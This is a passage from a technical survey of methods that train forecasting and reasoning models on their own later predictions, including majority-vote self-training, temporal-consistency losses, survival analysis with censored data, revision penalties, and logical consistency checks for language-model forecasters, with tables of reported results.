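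Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models by comparing the update from majority votes with the update from correct answers. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two, correcting for noise from the random choice of problems. The corrected cosine was 1 on every model, within the margin of error, so the two updates pointed in the same direction.

They then corrupted the correct rewards by reversing some of them, either at random or by a shared rule based on the length of the solution. The table gives the corrected cosine with the uncorrupted update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

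| Rewards reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The update still pointed in the correct direction when 30% of rewards were reversed at random, but it pointed slightly away from that direction when the same share was reversed by length.

Training on majority votes could also correct wrong majority answers on problems outside the training set. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a standard test. After 20 steps of this training, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as new samples would correct by chance.

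These results fit with the later collapse. Wilson and colleagues' main runs lasted only 20 steps, and Shafayat and colleagues' model was still improving at step 400. Even over nine early steps, the errors of successive updates added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, and by the time a model answers "1" to everything, its errors clearly share a direction. Training on correct answers raised the accuracy of the majority answer on the full test from 74.7% to 84.5%, whereas training on majority votes raised it only to 77.2%.

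Wilson and colleagues also disagree with Shafayat and colleagues about labels fixed in advance. They found that the original model's votes were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced much less of the correct update. Fixed labels may be safer in long training runs but less useful in short ones.

A large batch of questions could cancel the effect of a forecaster's mistakes if they are unrelated. For example, a wrong belief about one country's election law affects few questions. But a model that overrates the chance of dramatic events makes the same mistake on thousands of questions. Larger batches would not remove that bias, but resolved outcomes would reveal it.

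### How a wrong answer locks in

Majority voting can settle on a wrong answer because of an early accident of sampling. If two answers are almost equally likely, a small sample may favour either one, and the next update makes the favoured answer more likely to win again. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the chance that the initial runner-up overtakes the leader. In the simplest case, where the model can adjust every answer separately, it is approximately

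P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > g/s)

Here g is the logarithm of the ratio between the two starting probabilities, s is the accumulated sampling noise, and Z is a standard normal variable. If the model starts with 33% on one answer and 30% on the other, g is about 0.095. If s is 0.19, the model settles on the initially less likely answer 31% of the time. The noise is proportional to the square root of the step size, so cutting the learning rate to a quarter halves s and lowers that chance to 16%. A lower learning rate therefore makes the model more likely to settle on the answer that started with the higher probability, even if that answer is wrong.

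In a real network, an update that lowers a third answer also moves the two leading answers, often by different amounts. This adds an offset to g. Hwang and colleagues calculate the offset from the model's gradients before training, and the simple formula fails badly without it.

They tested the theory on ten-option exam questions with three models from the Qwen and Llama families, using 500 questions for each model. Before training, they ran simulations to predict which answer would win each question. The Brier scores of these predictions were 0.057 to 0.084 better than those of a statistical model fitted to the results afterwards. Questions also influenced one another during training. When the model trained on 64 questions with shared weights, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when the model trained on each question alone.

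Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95%. Where they continued training to 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions changed its leading answer. The answers were single letters, so the result may not carry over to long solutions or to probabilities.

True labels are probably most useful before this point, on questions where the leading answers are close. Hwang and colleagues suggest using their predictions to choose such questions. A label that arrives later may have no effect. If all 32 solutions give the same wrong answer, they all earn a reward of 0, and a method that learns by comparing solutions gets no training signal. A forecaster trained directly on the Brier score does not have this problem, because a forecast of 95% still has a gradient when the event does not happen.

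### What a few correct answers add

In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a limited number of correct answers helps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different mixtures of labelled problems (those with correct answers) and unlabelled ones. The accuracy figures below are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Labelled problems | Unlabelled problems | Reward on unlabelled problems | Accuracy |
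|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no training | 19.0% |
| 0 | 45,000 | majority vote | 38.2% |
| 0 | 45,000 | confidence | 38.3% |
| 1,000 | 0 | none | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | majority vote | 39.2% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | low uncertainty per token | 40.0% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | majority vote, selected problems only | 42.6% |
| 4,000 | 0 | none | 43.1% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | majority vote, selected problems only | 45.6% |
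| 45,000 | 0 | none | 45.5% |

Training on 1,000 labelled problems alone worked better than training on 45,000 unlabelled ones. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems to the labelled set changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.6 points, depending on the reward. When Yang and colleagues selected which of those 3,000 to use, accuracy rose by 3.2 points, close to the 3.7 points that labels for all 3,000 would have added.

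The selection rule compares how the model's performance develops over time:

1. For each labelled problem, record the share of solutions that match the correct answer at each pass through the data.
2. For each unlabelled problem, record the share that match the majority answer.
3. Train only on the labelled problems at first, while continuing to record both.
4. Average the records of the labelled problems, and measure how similar each unlabelled record is to this average.
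5. Train on the unlabelled problems with the most similar records, and add their records to the reference set.

Similarity is again measured by a cosine, which depends on the shape of a record but not its overall level. Suppose the labelled problems average 20%, 40% and 60% over three passes. An unlabelled problem with 30%, 50% and 80% has a similarity of 0.999, one that stays at 90% has 0.93, and one that falls from 60% to 40% to 20% has 0.71. The rule therefore favours problems on which agreement grows as the model learns from correct answers over those on which agreement is constant, as it would also be in a collapsed model.

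The rule also helped when the labels came from a different subject. Yang and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 labelled maths problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from other fields, then tested it on general reasoning and science. The model scored 45.8% when majority votes served as the answers to all the unlabelled problems. Training on the same kinds of problems with majority votes and no correct answers had given 48.9%, so the maths labels did not keep the model accurate in other subjects. When the rule selected which unlabelled problems to use, the model scored 56.9%, close to the 57.8% it reached with all 2,000 problems labelled.

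This resembles the earlier example in which weather outcomes don't improve treaty forecasts, except that here the right selection rule did transfer something useful between subjects. Developers of a forecasting model could try a similar rule, training on an unresolved question only if its forecasts change in the same way as those on resolved questions. This is harder for real events, because news can raise or lower the forecast for a single question even if the model is learning well.

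The results do not establish a minimum share of labeled problems. In the mixtures above, one problem in four was labeled with its correct answer, a much larger share than the theoretical thresholds for spreading labels over a graph. The benefit also depended more on selection than on the share of labels, since the simple mixtures had the same number of labels.

### An earlier attempt: contrast-consistent search

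The idea of finding correct answers through consistency predates majority-vote training. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a model's knowledge in its activations. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trained a small classifier on these activations without changing the model's weights. For each yes-no question, the classifier took the activations for the question with "yes" attached and with "no" attached, and gave each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no".

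The two versions contradict each other, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The consistency term is therefore (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))². Answering 50% to everything makes this term zero, which is hedged collapse. Burns and colleagues added a confidence term, the square of the smaller probability, to rule this out.

| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
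| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row would also allow a classifier to answer "yes" to everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of each version, which removes the general difference between text ending in "yes" and text ending in "no". Over ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a classifier trained on correct answers.

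Even so, a classifier can have a loss of zero without tracking truth. For example, it could answer "yes" with certainty whenever a question mentions a person and "no" otherwise, much like the forecasts based on the number of letters in a question. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) objects that consistency and confidence do not distinguish knowledge from other features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise warns that, once the difference between "yes" and "no" is removed, the most prominent remaining feature may have nothing to do with knowledge.

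The loss also does not determine which of the two groups of answers is "yes". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the correct answers and reported the better score, though they describe a way to decide, in principle, without labels.

### Simultaneous answers and successive forecasts

All of these experiments compare answers that a model gives based on the same information. Thirty-two solutions to a maths problem differ only through random sampling, and the majority answer is based on the same facts as the others. In a forecast chain, the later forecast can draw on more news, so it can correct the August forecast in a way that a vote among August forecasts could not.

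This could delay collapse or make it less likely, but none of these studies measures either effect. The 1,000-step figure applies to majority votes on maths problems, and a forecaster trained toward its own later probabilities could collapse sooner or much later.

The experiments also don't include a time horizon. Yang and colleagues could label any problem they chose, so their results don't show whether outcomes for short-term forecasts keep long-term forecasts accurate. Testing that requires a model that answers the same question before and after it learns something new.

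## Experiments that train for consistency over time and keep the outcomes

Maystre and colleagues ran the most direct test of combining self-generated targets with real outcomes. They trained text classifiers that revised their predictions after every token, with the text's true label as the outcome.

### Mixing later predictions with the outcome

Their loss is called TC-λ, where TC stands for temporal consistency. It uses the mixed targets described earlier, in which λ sets the balance between the true label and the model's later predictions. For a chain of four predictions, p₁ to p₄, and a label y, the targets are:

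- z₄ = y
- z₃ = λy + (1 − λ)p₄
- z₂ = λ²y + (1 − λ)(p₃ + λp₄)
- z₁ = λ³y + (1 − λ)(p₂ + λp₃ + λ²p₄)

The weights in each line add up to 1, so every target is a valid probability. The program computes the targets backwards from the label, using zₜ = λzₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ)pₜ₊₁. It then applies a stop-gradient to the targets and minimises the cross-entropy between each target and the prediction at the same step.

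Suppose the four predictions are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the event happens. The targets depend on λ as follows:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Target, λ = 0 | 60% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Target, λ = 0.5 | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Target, λ = 0.9 | 92% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Target, λ = 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Maystre and colleagues fine-tuned models from OPT, an older family of open language models, on four sets of labelled texts. The models had to sort medical abstracts into 23 categories, newsgroup posts into 20 groups, film reviews into positive or negative, and news articles into four topics. For each set, they chose the λ that gave the highest accuracy on full texts held out from training. The table gives results for the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. Each pair of accuracies shows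 training on labels alone on the left and TC-λ on the right.

| Texts | λ | Labels' share of the targets | After 4 tokens | After 16 tokens | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 0.95 | 7% | 30.5%, 33.7% | 65.5%, 68.3% | 81.1%, 81.8% |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.98 | 13% | 27.7%, 33.4% | 40.1%, 44.7% | 89.0%, 88.5% |
| Film reviews | 0.80 | 2% | 63.5%, 64.7% | 74.7%, 75.7% | 94.4%, 94.9% |
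| News articles | 0.90 | 20% | 80.0%, 81.4% | 92.6%, 93.0% | 94.8%, 95.0% |

The third column, calculated from the formula for the targets, gives the label's average weight over all the steps of a text of median length. The weight is much smaller at early steps than at late ones. A median medical abstract has 270 tokens, so the label's weight in the target for the fourth prediction is 0.95²⁶⁶, or about one in a million. The classifier's early predictions were therefore trained almost entirely on its later ones, yet they became more accurate than predictions trained directly on the label. This is good evidence that outcomes near the end of a chain can anchor predictions hundreds of steps earlier.

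The gains were largest early in the text, where the label is a noisy guide to what the classifier could predict from the words so far. On full texts, the gains were under one percentage point, and accuracy on newsgroup posts fell slightly. For newsgroup posts cut off after 16 tokens, a separate model trained only on texts of that length was more accurate still, at 47.3%.

On full texts, the best values of λ were between 0.8 and 0.98, which correspond to targets based on predictions roughly 5 to 50 tokens ahead. Maystre and colleagues also tried a range of values on the medical abstracts. The best value depended on how much of the text the classifier had read, but it was never λ = 1, which is training on labels alone. They then trained OPT models of three sizes on the abstracts and measured how often each model ranked a text in a category above one outside it. A model trained on labels alone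 had to be about ten times larger to match one trained with TC-λ. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the advantage may not hold for the models that developers would use as forecasters.

Another experiment is closer to forecasting, because the outcome did not yet exist when the model made its predictions. Maystre and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, write 32 solutions to each of 7,473 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem and trained verifiers to predict, after every token, whether the finished solution would be correct. After only eight tokens, the TC-λ verifier distinguished correct from incorrect solutions almost 70% of the time, clearly better than a verifier trained on outcomes alone. A constant forecast would have been right 50% of the time, because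 half the solutions were correct.

They then used the verifier to save computation. The model started twice as many solutions as it needed, stopped each after ten tokens, and finished only the half that the verifier rated highest. For the same accuracy, this took 23% to 33% fewer tokens than finishing every solution. Any verifier that can somewhat distinguish good solutions from bad ones early on would save tokens this way, so these savings do not measure the advantage of TC-λ over training on outcomes.

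All of these chains ended in a known outcome, and even the smallest text collection had more than 11,000 labelled texts. The experiments show that a model can learn well when it generates most of its own targets, but they did not test training in which most chains have no known outcome.

### Patients whose outcome nobody observes

Medical studies often end while many of the patients are still alive. Statisticians call these patients censored, because their records show a minimum survival time but not a time of death. Models in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that predicts the time until an event, must learn from both censored and complete records. Survival analysis is therefore the closest existing test of anchoring forecasts to partly known outcomes.

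Maystre and Russo (2022), in *Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis*, trained a model to predict a patient's risk of dying in each interval between future visits, provided the patient survives until then. Their method works as follows:

1. For the interval that starts at the present visit, use what happened as the target: 1 if the patient died before the next visit, and 0 otherwise.
2. For each later interval, use the risk that the model predicts for that same interval at the next visit. Weight this target by the predicted chance of surviving until the interval begins.
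3. Fit the model to these targets, calculate new targets, and repeat.

Each pass extends the facts in step 1 to horizons one interval longer, much as outcomes spread back to earlier forecasts in the two-state example. Maystre and Russo prove that K passes give the correct risks for K intervals from any starting guess, if the probabilities of moving between states are known and the model stores each state separately.

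Forecasters could use the same structure for questions that ask whether something will happen by a given date. A model's forecast that a government will fall within twelve months can be trained on its forecast a month later for the remaining eleven. One-month forecasts resolve every month in every country. Training would therefore not require following any one government for a full year, provided the model knows enough about each government's present situation and the risks do not change over time.

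This structure also makes censoring a less severe test than it first appears. If a patient attends six visits and is alive at the last, the record contains five intervals in which the patient did not die, and each is a real outcome for a short-range forecast. The share of censored patients therefore overstates how much of the data lacks outcomes. An election question has no such intermediate outcomes, because the winner is decided all at once.

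Maystre and Russo tested temporal-difference training in a simulation with few recorded deaths. Each of many treatments has ten patients, who become either healthy, with a 2% risk of dying per step, or sick, with a 4% risk. Observation stops after five steps, when roughly nine in ten patients are still alive, so each treatment has about one recorded death. The usual method, landmarking, trains the prediction at every visit directly on the recorded survival time, and one death provides very little information about a treatment. Temporal-difference training ranked the treatments more accurately as their number grew, although each still had only ten patients, because the two states pool data from all the patients, as the shared checkout page did in the online shop.

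Maystre and Russo then compared the methods on two medical studies and a simulated random walk, using up to about 200 sequences in most comparisons.

| Data | Censored | Result of temporal-difference training |
|---|---|---|
| 312 patients with a liver disease | 55.1% | better than landmarking, even with all the training data |
| 467 patients with HIV | 59.7% | better than landmarking, but about equal to using only each patient's first visit |
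| Simulated random walk | 21.9% | as accurate as landmarking with roughly a quarter of the sequences |

Maystre and Russo attribute the weak result on the HIV data to the records, which track only one changing measurement, so the model's predictions at later visits contain little new information for training its earlier ones. Their Brier scores, averaged over horizons, show the same pattern, so the gains were not limited to ranking patients.

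### Larger networks and sparser events

Repeatedly refitting a large neural network to fixed targets is slow. If the targets are instead updated at every training step, they change as fast as the model does. Vargas Vieyra and Frossard (2024), in *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency*, took the targets from a second network that slowly follows the main one, much like BYOL's target network.

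The speed of this second network made a large difference. The tests used simulated sequences of up to 100 steps, about 20% of them censored. They measured the average Brier score and the concordance index, which is the share of pairs that a model ranks in the right order. A constant forecast has a concordance index of 0.5.

| Distance the target network moves at each update | Concordance index | Average Brier score |
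|---|---|---|
| 1% of the way | 0.682 | 0.285 |
| 10% of the way | 0.726 | 0.172 |
| all the way | 0.659 | 0.199 |

Targets are unstable if the target network moves all the way to the trained network at each update, and out of date if it moves too slowly. When it moved 10% of the way, the models also varied much less from one training set to another. The differences were smaller in sequences of up to 30 steps, so the handling of targets is likely to matter more when training on long chains of forecasts than on short ones.

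Vargas Vieyra and Frossard then tested the method on larger datasets with two kinds of network, a transformer and an older recurrent model called Dynamic-DeepHit. For each dataset, they compared concordance and Brier scores at several dates and horizons. The table shows how often temporal-difference training with the slow target network beat both ordinary training and the version with fast-moving targets.

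| Data | Sequences | Censored | Transformer | Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to Scania trucks | 5,000 | 90.5% | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Simulated aircraft engines | 200 | about 50% | 17 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Simulated random walk | 10,000 | about 22% | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The trucks are the most interesting case because only 475 of the 5,000 needed the repair during the study, so about nine in ten sequences were censored. With the transformer, temporal-difference training did better than ordinary training in every comparison, though only seven of the differences were statistically significant. It also ranked the trucks better, which a model in hedged collapse could hardly have done. With Dynamic-DeepHit, ordinary training did better in 15 of the 18 comparisons, five of them significantly. Self-generated targets can therefore help when this many sequences are censored, but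 whether they do depends on the network.

Even here, outcomes were less scarce than one might infer from the 90.5%. The full collection that the researchers drew these trucks from has an average of about 48 sets of readings per vehicle. A truck that never needed the repair therefore still supplied dozens of observations showing that it had not needed the repair yet.

The scoring also assumes that censoring is independent of the outcome, which would often be false for unresolved forecasting questions. For example, a question can stay open because an unusual situation leads to a dispute over what counts as a ceasefire. Long-range questions are a more serious problem because all the recent ones are unresolved.

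Forecast dates can also be irregular, because news does not arrive on a schedule. Fah, Greiner and Dixon (2026), in *Temporally consistent survival prediction for non-uniform longitudinal data*, propose a version of the method for patients whose visits come at uneven intervals.

### Penalties on revisions in time-series forecasting

Companies that order supplies based on a sales forecast lose money when the forecast changes a month later. Some researchers therefore train forecasting networks for both accuracy and small revisions. Training for small revisions is close to using a consistency loss with gradients flowing into both forecasts, so it should eventually make forecasts less responsive to news.

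The best-studied example is N-BEATS-S, which Van Belle and colleagues introduced in 2023 as an extension of a time-series network called N-BEATS. It minimises

(1 − c) × forecast error + c × size of revisions

where c is the weight of the penalty and a revision is the difference between two successive forecasts for the same months. In a follow-up, Caljon, Vercauteren and colleagues (2024), in *Using dynamic loss weighting to boost improvements in forecast stability*, warn that a fixed, fairly high c might trap training near a constant forecast.

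They tested several ways of setting c. These are results for 48,000 monthly series, with errors and revisions both measured relative to the usual month-to-month change in each series:

| Weight of the penalty, c | Forecast error | Size of revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.266 | 0.556 |
| 0.025 | 1.256 | 0.537 |
| 0.275 | 1.274 | 0.364 |
| drawn at random between 0 and 1 at each training step | 1.354 | 0.224 |
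| adjusted automatically by a method called Uncertainty Weighting | 1.526 | 0.146 |

A small penalty made the forecasts slightly more accurate. At c = 0.275, revisions were 35% smaller than without a penalty, and the error was 0.6% larger. In the bottom row, revisions were 74% smaller but the error was 21% larger. The models in the last two rows also used lower learning rates, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. However, Caljon and colleagues found the same pattern when they drew c at random between zero and a maximum. As they raised the maximum, revisions shrank almost linearly, while the error fell at first and then rose.

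In the earlier example with two states, any such penalty made the forecasts worse because every revision was justified. Real networks also revise their forecasts in response to noise. A small penalty presumably removes mostly these revisions, and a larger one also suppresses the response to real information.

New data changed the forecasts less, but the forecasts did not collapse to one value. Even with Uncertainty Weighting, the average percentage error was 10.6%, compared with 9.1% without a penalty. A single number for 48,000 series of very different sizes would have had a much larger error. The loss still included actual values for every series, which kept each forecast near the right level.

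The timing of the penalty may also matter. On a smaller dataset of 1,428 series, one automatic method first lowered c and then raised it to about 0.27. Another method compared the gradients of the two goals, which were almost unrelated at the start of training but partly aligned later. Caljon and colleagues conclude that a network should become reasonably accurate before training puts much weight on stability. A forecasting team could follow the same order by training on resolved questions before adding self-generated targets.

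*Beyond Accuracy* (Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues, 2026) applied a revision penalty to a simple statistical model on 414 hourly series. For a typical series, successive forecasts of the same hour varied 15.8% less than those of a conventionally trained model. The error was 3.9% larger one hour ahead, but the forecasts were more accurate from three hours ahead onward, by up to about 6%.

The comparison can't establish that the consistency penalty caused the improvement in long-range forecasts. The conventional model had learned only from errors one hour ahead, whereas the new loss also included errors up to 24 hours ahead. Training on longer horizons alone could explain the improvement. A model trained on the same horizons with no penalty would have separated the two effects.

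Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty treats all revisions alike. If the temperature suddenly drops, a retailer should raise its forecast for winter clothing, but the loss penalises that change as much as a pointless one. They suggest penalising only revisions that do not improve accuracy. But a developer has to know the outcome to identify those revisions, so this would not help with unresolved questions.

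More recent work extends the penalty from forecasts of single numbers to forecasts of a range of possible values. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) compares models trained with this penalty to models trained without it on the same number of samples, which makes the penalty's effect easier to isolate.

Developers can also stabilise forecasts without changing the loss. *Temporal Stability in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues, 2017) smoothed successive predictions of the outcomes of business processes, which made the predictions steadier but slightly less accurate. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) proposes interpolating between forecasts after training, and *Forking-Sequences* (2025) averages the forecasts that a network makes at different times for the same date.

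Smoothing a model's forecasts after training cannot make the underlying model collapse, but the smoothed forecasts can violate the martingale condition. Suppose a model raises its forecast from 50% to 70%, and its developers publish the midpoint, 60%. If no news arrives the next month, the model stays at 70% and the published forecast rises to 65%, halfway between 60% and 70%. Anyone who knows the method could have predicted that revision.

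### The decisive experiment is missing

None of these studies gradually removes the outcomes while keeping everything else the same. Maystre and Russo varied the number of patients but not the share who were censored. Vargas Vieyra and Frossard's datasets range from about 20% to 90.5% censored, but they also differ in subject, size and length. Caljon and colleagues changed the weight of the outcomes in the loss, but every series still had its outcomes. These studies therefore do not show at what share of resolved chains forecasts begin to lose discrimination, or whether there is a sharp threshold.

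The medical abstracts would be convenient for testing this. Researchers could hide the labels of 50%, 90%, 99% and finally all of the 11,520 training texts. At 99%, about 115 labels would remain, or five per category. For an unlabelled text, the targets could start from the classifier's own last prediction, so that z₄ = p₄ in a chain of four. That text would then provide no training signal for the last prediction, so the classifier could learn to make that prediction only from labelled texts.

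At each share of labelled texts, the researchers would need to compare TC-λ with a classifier trained only on those texts. Otherwise, they could mistake what the classifier learned from the labels for a benefit of the unlabelled chains. They should also run a version without the stop-gradient, and measure both how accurate the predictions are and how much they vary between texts.

Hiding labels at random would still make the task easier than forecasting, because the labelled and unlabelled texts would be alike. A second version could hide the labels of all the long texts and keep those of the short ones. The classifier would then have to apply what it learned from short texts to long ones, just as a forecasting model must generalize to long-running questions if its only resolved questions closed within a few months.

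## Tests of forecasters: what consistency reveals about accuracy

Developers who lack outcomes for training usually lack them for testing too. They can't yet score a forecast of an event in 2028, but they can compare it with the same model's answers to related questions. If a model gives both main US parties a 60% chance of winning the next presidential election, at least one answer is wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten checks of this kind and measured how well they predict accuracy.

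### Ten checks on related questions

The researchers used a language model to write groups of logically related questions. They put each question to a forecaster separately and checked whether the answers were consistent. They measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A trader who moves a forecast from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

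If a model gives 70% to a question and 40% to a rewording of it, a trader who moves both to 55.5% earns 0.095 whatever happens. Answers of 50% and 60% to a question and its negation allow a profit of 0.01, the threshold for a violation. Answers of 89% and 1% are also ten points away from totalling 100%, but they allow a profit of 0.057 because the logarithmic score penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. A second, "frequentist" measure accounts for the random error of a forecaster who estimates each probability from a limited number of simulated futures.

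Paleka and colleagues tested 15 set-ups of models from the GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 families, all since superseded. They used 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions had resolved by late August 2024, so the researchers could also compute Brier scores. In the table, f is the forecast, and the last two columns give the correlation between the guaranteed profit and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

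| Check | Condition | Constant 50% | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | f(P) + f(not P) = 1 | passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | f(P) = f(Q) if P and Q are equivalent | passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | f(P) ≤ f(Q) if P implies Q | passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | f(P) + f(Q) = f(P or Q) + f(P and Q) | passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | f(P and Q) is at most the smaller of f(P) and f(Q), and at least f(P) + f(Q) − 1 | passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
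| Or | f(P or Q) is at least the larger of f(P) and f(Q), and at most their sum | passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | f(P or Q) = f(P) + f(Q and not P) | fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | f(P) × f(Q given P) = f(P and Q) | fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | the same for three events | fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | f(P) = f(P given Q) × f(Q) + f(P given not Q) × (1 − f(Q)) | passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |

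The correlations range from 0.92 for one conditional check to below zero for three checks on the news questions. With 15 forecasters at most, a correlation below about 0.5 is hard to distinguish from zero. Averaged over all ten checks, the guaranteed profit had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The error rate on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, correlated with the Brier score nearly as strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the relationship may exist because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

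They also point out that a forecaster could pass Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence by answering 50% to everything. For ExpEvidence, the right-hand side is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5,

which equals f(P). Any other constant c passes as well, since c × c + c × (1 − c) = c. This check is the martingale condition with the answer to Q as tomorrow's news, so it has the same weakness.

Under the conditions in the table, a constant forecast of 50% passes four more checks, for seven out of ten. It allows guaranteed profits of about 0.17 on But, 0.07 on Cond and 0.19 on CondCond, and nothing on the others. Its average is 0.042, compared with 0.06 for OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time. By this measure, an uninformative forecaster is more consistent than o1-mini, though less consistent than the smaller GPT-4o mini, which averaged 0.030.

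The three checks that the constant fails had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions, perhaps because passing them requires giving different probabilities to different questions. But those differences need not contain any information about the world. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is hard without a consistent model of the world, but a forecaster could pass all ten by recognising the logical form of each question and treating every basic question as an independent coin toss. It would answer 50% to P, 25% to "P and Q", 75% to "P or Q" and 50% to "Q given P", and its Brier score on the basic questions would still be 0.25.

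### Adjusting forecasts to be more consistent

If inconsistent forecasters tend to be inaccurate, removing the inconsistency might make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a procedure they call ArbitrageForecaster. It generates questions related to the one asked, gets the model's forecast for each, and replaces the original forecast with the one the trader would set. Repeating the procedure on its own output makes the forecasts more consistent still. These are the results for GPT-4o mini on the news questions after four rounds:

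| Check used for the adjustment | Guaranteed profit on that check | Average over ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every adjustment improved the check it was based on, but two of the four made the forecasts less accurate. Adjusting for Negation also raised violations of Cond from 0.062 to 0.131. The Paraphrase adjustment averages (in log-odds) the model's answers to several wordings of a question, so it may have helped by cancelling random error, which has little to do with logic. Paleka and colleagues conclude that a model trained on these measures could learn to score well on them without forecasting any better.

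Later work achieved a larger improvement by also training on outcomes. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with forecasts from GPT-5.1 with news search. For each question, they generated its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of increasingly general events. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with their reasoning, and revise them together. The training loss gave roughly equal weight to three terms: the Brier score, violations of consistency, and distance from the original forecasts. The Brier term covered only the original questions, because the generated ones had no outcomes.

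They tested the result on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a continually updated forecasting benchmark, and compared it with several alternatives. Negative numbers are improvements over the original forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations by alternatives and negations | Change in violations by more general events |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
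| average of ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| nearest fully consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation changed accuracy in opposite directions, so perfect consistency does not determine whether forecasts get better or worse. The most accurate method left some violations. Without the forecaster's reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%. Because the loss included real outcomes, the improvement is evidence for combining consistency with outcome anchoring, but it is little evidence about consistency on its own.

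Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies the ten checks to Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. Measured by guaranteed profit, violations of the And check fell by 75% and violations of the Consequence check fell by 67%. Results on the Negation check got worse.

### Squared revisions and the fall in uncertainty

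Checks on related questions compare forecasts made at the same time. For a forecast chain, a closer test comes from Augenblick and Rabin, who compare how much a forecaster's probabilities move with how much more certain they become. They measure movement by the squared revisions and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a revision from p to p′, the two are related by

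(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

Under the martingale condition, p′ equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The expected squared revision must therefore equal the expected fall in p(1 − p). If the outcome counts as the last forecast, p(1 − p) ends at zero, so the squared revisions over the whole chain must add up, on average, to the p(1 − p) of the first forecast. For example, the chance that two fair coins both land heads is 0.25, so the sum must average 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the forecast is revised after each flip, the squared revisions add up to 5/16 when the first coin lands heads and 1/16 when it lands tails, which average 3/16.

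If the test leaves out the outcome, every constant forecast passes, because both sides of the equation are zero. When the outcome is included, a constant forecast is revised only once, at the end, and the average squared revision is its Brier score.

| Constant forecast | Share of events that happen | Average squared revision | p(1 − p) of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
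| 80% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
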